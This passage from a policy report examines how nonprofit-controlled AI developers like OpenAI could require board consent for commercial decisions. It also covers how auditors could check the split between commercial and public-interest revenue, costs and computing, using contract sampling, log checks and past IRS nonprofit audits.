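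The next table applies this list and the memorandum to OpenAI's recent decisions and to the share sale it confidentially filed for in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*).

| Event | California memorandum | Model list |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising in ChatGPT | No trigger | Consent after the pilot |
| Pentagon contract | No trigger, unless it counts as a safety issue | Consent |
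| Cerebras contract | No trigger | Consent, because of its size and the directors' shares |
| Stock-market listing | Depends on the new shares' voting rights and any change to the nonprofit's rights | Consent |
| More ChatGPT subscribers | No trigger | None, unless the share of computing rises |

Advertising shows why the list needs a trigger based on the type of income. In its first months, advertising would have brought in too little to set off a trigger based on percentages, but it gives OpenAI a reason to keep people using ChatGPT for longer and to learn more about them. The 90-day pilot lets the company gather evidence before the directors decide. They might well approve, since advertising can pay for free access, and they could attach conditions on the use of personal data.

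A monetary threshold would also have missed OpenAI's first defence contract, a 2025 deal with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, because that was a small fraction of the company's yearly revenue. The harder problem is that directors cannot judge a classified project without security clearance. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to reveal whether the safety committee reviewed the contract, which OpenAI could answer without disclosing secrets.

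The Cerebras contract would have triggered the rule on two grounds. Its $20 billion price is well above a quarter of OpenAI's revenue at its November 2026 rate, which is $12.5 billion, and three OpenAI leaders owned shares in Cerebras. The memorandum requires OpenAI to have a conflict of interest policy but does not give the nonprofit a vote on such deals.

A rise in the commercial share of income is a better trigger for approval at small organisations than at large ones. Tern's $2 million contract would raise that share from 25% to 37.5%, so its director would need consent. OpenAI already gets nearly all its income from customers, so its share can hardly rise. For large companies, the commercial share of computing is more useful. Paying customers accounted for about 27% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026. If that rose to 37% a year later, a nonprofit with this rule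 would have to decide whether research could do without the extra computing.

Managers would look for ways around the list, such as running one pilot after another or keeping each customer just under 10%. The deciders could limit this by counting related contracts together and allowing one pilot for each type of income. They should avoid adding a trigger after every dispute, because part-time directors who receive weekly requests will soon approve most of them without reading them.

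### Approval in a race

Waiting for approval would cost companies little for most commercial decisions, though they may object that it would let competitors get ahead. If advertising would bring OpenAI $2 billion a year from the first day, a 30-day review would cost it at most $164 million, or a little over one day of its revenue, and less if the review ran during the pilot. Large contracts, share sales and mergers already take months to negotiate, so a company that asks early may lose no time.

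The objection is stronger when directors refuse a deal. If they turn down a military contract, a competitor without such a rule may sign it, perhaps with weaker safeguards. The public-interest developer then loses the income and the public gains nothing. Directors should take this into account, but a company could make the same argument about any profitable deal. Directors could ask what the competitor would do differently, and approve the contract on condition that OpenAI keeps the safeguards that made it the better supplier.

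Delaying a new model hurts a developer more than delaying a contract, because the model may lead its competitors for only a few months. OpenAI also argues that spreading AI widely is safer than concentrating it, since more people can then help society adapt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). On that view, delays also reduce safety. But OpenAI has accepted that its directors must ignore shareholders' interests in these decisions. Its charter also commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help that project instead. Having promised to stop competing in some circumstances, OpenAI cannot easily argue that a delay of a few weeks is intolerable.

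A shared rule would remove most of the disadvantage. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Commercial triggers would need much less cooperation. California and Delaware could apply the same short list of triggers to every nonprofit-controlled developer and PBC under their supervision, although developers without a public-interest role could still move first.

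## Auditing the split

A body that decides on approvals or enforces a cap needs figures it can trust, and at first only the developer has them. An audit of the split between commercial and public-interest work would check those figures against contracts, computing logs and other records that outsiders don't see. Most large companies already pay for a yearly financial audit, but it isn't designed to check this split.

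### What an ordinary audit leaves out

In a financial audit, an independent accounting firm gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts as a whole are free of material misstatement, meaning misstatement large enough to influence people who rely on the accounts. Auditors often start from a rule of thumb for materiality, such as 0.5% to 1% of revenue. At 1%, the accounts of a developer with $50 billion of sales could contain a $400 million error, about ten times what the OpenAI Foundation gave away in 2025, without the auditor having to object.

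Moving a cost from the commercial account to the public-interest account is a bigger problem because it doesn't change the company's total costs, so an ordinary auditor would have no error to report.

The usual accounting headings do little to separate OpenAI's commercial spending from its public-interest spending. *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (The Energy Mag, 2026), which relays a Financial Times report, puts the company's audited 2025 spending at about $34 billion, including roughly $19 billion on research and development and almost $6 billion on sales and marketing. Sales and marketing is plainly commercial, but research could serve either purpose, and the remaining $9 billion or so presumably includes running ChatGPT for both paying and free users. On these figures alone, the commercial share could be anything from about 18% to nearly 100%.

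A funder or regulator can order a separate check called an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, in which the client and the accountant agree on a list of tests and the accountant reports the results without giving an overall opinion. The list for an AI developer would have six steps: set the definitions, reconcile the totals, test contracts, check the allocation keys, review prices between affiliates, and recalculate the share under other keys.

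### Definitions and totals

The auditor starts with the documents that define commercial revenue, the total, the companies in the group, the period and the allocation key. Comparing them with the previous year's versions would catch managers who had changed a rule to improve the result, but not a rule that was badly chosen from the start.

OpenAI's revenue varies widely with the definition used. Its headline figure in late 2026 was about $50 billion a year. According to *OpenAI: Hohes Umsatzwachstum ist für die Finanzierung zentral* (2026), an analysis by the German financial site onvista, that figure counts only sales through OpenAI's own platform, and adding sales through other companies' platforms could raise it to between $61 billion and $63 billion. The headline figure also projects recent sales over a full year, and expected revenue for 2026 is only $35 billion. A charge on sales at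 the illustrative rates of 2%, 5% and 10% would cost OpenAI $1.4 billion on $35 billion of sales and $3.4 billion on $62 billion.

The auditor then adds up the separate accounts and compares the sum with the audited totals. Tern Lab's accounts should add up to $12 million of income and $6.5 million of training and serving costs. This step catches items that were left out or counted twice. It misses anything that managers have moved from one account to the other, so both of Tern's sets of books would pass.

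The auditor should also compare the accounts with the tax return, because managers may prefer a different allocation key in each. Tern could report a commercial surplus of $2 million to its donors and a deficit of $1 million to the IRS for the same activities, and only someone who read both documents would notice.

### Reading a sample of contracts

To check how the developer has classified its income, the auditor reads contracts and applies the written definition to what each party promised. The auditor can read every contract at a small organisation such as Wikimedia Enterprise, which had 16 paying customers in mid-2026, but needs to sample them if a developer has thousands.

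An auditor who reads 59 randomly chosen contracts and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the developer has misclassified fewer than 5% of its contracts. If 5% were misclassified, the chance that all 59 would be correct is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. With 58 contracts the chance is 5.1%, which is just too high. To rule out an error rate of p with 95% confidence, the auditor needs an error-free random sample of at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) contracts.

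| Error rate to rule out | Contracts to read if none is wrong | Contracts to read if one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The required sample size is nearly the same whether the developer has 5,000 contracts or 500,000. The auditor has to choose it in advance, because drawing more contracts until the result looks acceptable would invalidate the calculation. If one of 59 sampled contracts contains an error, the auditor can claim only that the error rate is below about 7.8%.

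The arithmetic also holds only if the auditor recognises every misclassified contract. If the auditor spots only half of the errors because side letters and emails are missing from the files, finding no errors in 59 contracts rules out an error rate of 10%, not 5%.

Which records an auditor samples matters as much as how many. A cap on commercial revenue gives managers a reason to record sales as grants, so the auditor should sample the grants and donations. Tern's director recorded $1.5 million of a $2 million sale as a research grant, and an auditor who sampled only the sales ledger would have seen a $500,000 contract.

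Auditing a random sample of agreements works badly when a few of them bring in most of the money. A developer might record $1 billion of grants under 1,000 agreements, with ten worth $60 million each and the other 990 averaging about $404,000. If one of the ten is really a sale, the developer has misclassified 0.1% of its agreements but 6% of the money. A random sample of 59 agreements has only a 5.9% chance of including it.

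The auditor can sample the agreements by dollar value. The auditor starts at a random dollar near the beginning of the ledger and picks every 16.9 millionth dollar after that, which gives 59 picks, then reads the agreement each picked dollar belongs to. Any agreement worth more than $16.9 million is certain to be picked, so the auditor reads all ten large ones. About 35 of the 59 picks land on those ten and the other 24 land on small ones, so the auditor reads about 34 agreements in all. If none is misclassified, the auditor can be 95% confident that misclassified agreements account for less than 5% of the money, which is the quantity a revenue cap limits.

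Dollar sampling rarely picks agreements that the developer has recorded at too low a value, such as one where the customer pays in computing credits that are booked at zero. No sample can include a contract that is missing from the list. The auditor can look for both by starting from the accounts that have access to the model and asking for the contract behind each one.

### Computing logs and staff time

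For joint costs, the auditor recalculates the allocation key from the underlying logs. This catches arithmetic errors, missing hours and formulas that differ from the published one. Gaps in the logs can prevent the auditor from confirming that the operator kept to a limit. If a cluster has a capacity of 10 million GPU-hours, and its logs label 1.9 million as customers' and leave 600,000 unlabelled, customers used between 19% and 25% of the capacity, which could be under or over a 20% limit.

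Labels can also be wrong, because the engineers who start a job usually choose its label. A team that adapts a model for a bank might record the work as research. The auditor can sample jobs by GPU-hours, just as it samples contracts by dollar value, and ask what each job produced and who used it. Some cases will stay unclear, because an experiment that looks like open research in March may improve a paid product in September.

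Records of staff time are weaker evidence because they are often estimates and AI agents now do part of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) values the median researcher's use of coding agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that would come to $600,000. List prices overstate what the agents cost OpenAI to run, but an allocation key that counted only people's hours would still leave out much of the effort. The developer would need to log which project each agent worked for.

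### Prices within the group, and other keys

When a nonprofit and its company trade with each other, the auditor compares their prices with those unrelated parties would agree on. This can expose a royalty set far too low, at least where comparable licences exist, but it misses favours that have no price, such as early access to research. Where services are free by agreement, as between OpenAI and its Foundation, the auditor can check only that both sides have recorded them.

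An auditor should also read in full a developer's contracts with companies in which its leaders hold shares, rather than rely on a sample. Sam Altman, for example, has personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

Finally, the auditor recalculates the result under every defensible allocation key. In the example of the developer that spent $100 million on training, the public-interest share of spending was 79%, 43%, 21% or 11%, depending on the key. If the developer's charter required at least 10%, it would comply under all four keys. If the charter required 40%, it would comply under only two, and the auditor should report that compliance depends on the key, unless the charter specified one. Recalculation can't correct an error that affects the result under every key, such as a wrong label in the computing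 logs.

### What checks on nonprofits have found

The best-documented check of a similar boundary is the IRS's review of American colleges and universities. In October 2008 the IRS sent questionnaires to 400 of them, selected at random, and used the answers to choose 34 for examination, according to McGuireWoods' *IRS Releases Final Report Tax Exempt Colleges*. The agency published its final report in April 2013, when 90% of the examinations were complete.

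IRS examiners added more than $90 million to the unrelated business income of the colleges they examined, 90% of which had reported too little, according to CLA's *IRS Report on Unrelated Business a Wake-Up Call for Colleges and Universities*. They also disallowed more than $170 million of losses, on 75% of the returns they examined. They disallowed more than $150 million of those losses because the colleges couldn't show that they came from a real trade or business, according to Venable's *IRS Releases Final Report on Nonprofit Colleges* (2013). The activities that most often led to changes included advertising, arenas, sports camps and golf courses.

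Colleges misallocated costs on nearly 60% of the returns examined, charging expenses from their exempt work against their taxable income, according to MSK's *IRS Issues Final Report on Colleges and Universities Compliance Project*. They also used losses from activities that lost money year after year to offset profits from other activities. Congress restricted such offsetting in 2017 by requiring nonprofits to calculate income from each unrelated trade separately.

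These rates don't apply to colleges in general. Mondaq's *Compensation and Unrelated Business Income Are Focus of IRS Colleges and Universities* explained that the IRS picked the 34 because their answers suggested possible problems. The IRS also acknowledged that 34 was too few for a statistically valid sample. The selection matters more than the number, because if the IRS had found that 90% of 34 randomly chosen colleges had underreported, it could have been 95% confident that at least three-quarters of all colleges had. The IRS (2013) nevertheless warned that the same problems "may well be present elsewhere across the tax-exempt sector".

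The colleges' errors made their commercial work look less profitable than it was, which lowered their tax. An AI nonprofit that wanted to reassure its donors would be tempted to make its commercial work look more profitable than it was. Auditors should therefore work out which error would benefit the managers before deciding where to look.

Research suggests that some nonprofits deliberately shift costs from exempt to taxable activities to save tax. Robert Yetman's *Tax-Motivated Expense Allocations by Nonprofit Organizations* (2001) found patterns in reported expenses consistent with this, but such patterns can't prove intent in any single case.

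Krishnan, Yetman and Yetman (2006), in *Expense Misreporting in Nonprofit Organizations*, studied nonprofits that reported spending nothing on fundraising. They concluded that at least some of the zeros were misreported, and that misreporting was less likely where a nonprofit used an outside accountant. This may be partly because honest organisations are more willing to hire one. Fundraising costs are also much easier to identify than the commercial share of a training run, so an outside accountant might make less difference at an AI developer.

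### OpenAI's yearly mission report

Paragraph 17 of OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General requires the company to publish, at least once a year, a report that demonstrates progress toward its mission. This report should be the closest thing to a public account of OpenAI's two roles, but the paragraph doesn't require the company to divide its income, costs or computing between commercial and public-interest work, or to have the report audited. The commitments that the Delaware Department of Justice announced don't include a yearly report.

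The restructuring closed in late October 2025, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain said the first report was due soon. There was no public sign of it by early December. Not For Private Gain said the report should cover eight topics, including how the safety committee has used its powers, how directors manage their two roles and whether a stock-market listing would affect the nonprofit's control. None of the eight is about how income or computing is split, but the group asked for specific figures on the money, staff and technology that the safety committee receives, so that the public could follow them over time.

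OpenAI already measures some of what such a report would need. In its November 2026 research update, it reported that its researchers' documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. Without a total, readers can't calculate safety's share of research time. For example, if that share was 5% in January, it would be about 5.9% in September if total research time grew by half, or 8.9% if the total stayed the same.

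General descriptions would be even less useful. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, an item-by-item scoring of the company's disclosures, gave OpenAI zero for explaining how it acquires training data because it had named only broad sources, such as public information and material from partners and users. A mission report that listed public-interest work without the amounts spent on it would deserve a similar score.

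### Who pays the auditor, and what the auditor may see

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, who may fear losing a client if they report bad news. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private firms to measure their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

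The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't establish how much the payment mattered. Pollution also has a true value that a second inspector can measure, unlike an allocation key. The repeat measurements would carry over best to contracts and logs, where a second accountant could read the same sample.

Delaware and California have already shown how this could work for OpenAI. Delaware hired its own lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, to assess the restructuring. California can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only for the few transactions that require notice. If OpenAI agreed to extend that arrangement to a yearly audit, the state would choose the auditor and the nonprofit would pay. A major funder could do the same for a laboratory such as Tern, although a government promoting its national AI champion might not want a harsh result.

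Developers will object that contracts and computing logs contain trade secrets. The logs could help a competitor estimate how efficiently a developer trains its models, and customers may not want anyone to know what they pay. OpenAI has accepted a way to manage similar risks in its safety work. In November 2026 it announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes arrangements that include a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and terms for publication. An accountant could read contracts and logs under the same arrangements, then publish only totals, error rates and percentages.

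Auditors also need an enforceable right of access. California can issue subpoenas, yet it is in dispute with OpenAI over how fully the company has answered them, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). A donor who relies on goodwill is in a much weaker position. Donors could make each payment conditional on the auditor's written confirmation that the developer has provided every record requested.

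### Checking computing records from outside

An auditor who sees only the developer's logs has to trust that they are complete. Cloud companies' bills for rented machines give an independent count of the hours. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and supply it, but a supplier paid by the hour has little reason to undercount.

An auditor can also check the developer's GPU logs against its electricity use. A data centre needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each Nvidia H100 chip, including cooling and other equipment, so a 100-megawatt site can run about 70,000 of them, or some 600 million GPU-hours a year. If the logs account for only 400 million, the auditor should ask whether the other third stood idle. Metered electricity use would help to settle this, because idle chips use much less power. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of large data centres from satellite images and public permits,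 so outsiders can do a rough version of this check without the developer's help.

Establishing what the machines were doing is much harder than measuring how much they were used. Training and serving users tend to produce different patterns of power use and network traffic, but these patterns don't show whether a request came from a paying customer, a free user, or an agent working for the developer's own researchers. Such agents now make a large number of requests. Auditors can therefore use hardware measurements to check total computing use, but they still need account records to work out the commercial share.

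*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes stronger methods, designed to check that countries keep to an agreement on AI. Its six largely independent approaches include security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. According to the paper, many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested. An audit of one company's accounts can't wait for them and doesn't need to, since a developer that has agreed to an audit is less likely than a hostile state to try hard to evade checks.

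Two simpler measures are available now. A developer could give the auditor a digital fingerprint of its logs every day, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited them. This would stop managers from rewriting the year's records unnoticed just before an audit, but it would not correct a label that was false from the start. The auditor could also interview engineers and ask them to sign statements about how they label jobs. OpenAI's protocol for its safety assessors already provides for employee discussions and attestation.

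### Figures a developer could publish

A developer could publish enough for outsiders to recalculate its commercial share without revealing customers' names or the details of a training run. The table uses Tern's figures after Tern signs the $2 million customer, and assumes an auditor has read all of Tern's contracts.

| Figure | Tern's entry | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Income by type, matching the audited total | $7.5 million in grants, $4.5 million in sales | The commercial share is 37.5% |
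| Sales through partners and affiliates | None | The share leaves out no outside sales |
| Largest customer and largest donor | 17% and 25% of income | Tern relies more on one donor than on any customer |
| Direct costs of each side, with joint costs separate | $2.5 million to serve customers, $4 million for training | Customers pay $2 million more than it costs to serve them |
| Computing time by type of user | Customers use 75% | Under a usage key, the commercial side loses $1 million |
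| Free or discounted services within the group | None | No subsidy passes through internal prices |
| Changes to definitions or keys | None | The figures are comparable with last year's |
| Contracts tested and errors found | All read, one error of $1.5 million | Managers had reported a share of 25% |

Readers could also use these figures to find the point at which grants begin to subsidise customers. Tern's customers pay $2 million more than it costs to serve them, which is half of the training bill. A donor who thinks customers should pay more than half of that bill would conclude that grants are subsidising them, while one who thinks Tern would have trained the same model anyway would conclude that customers are helping to pay for research.
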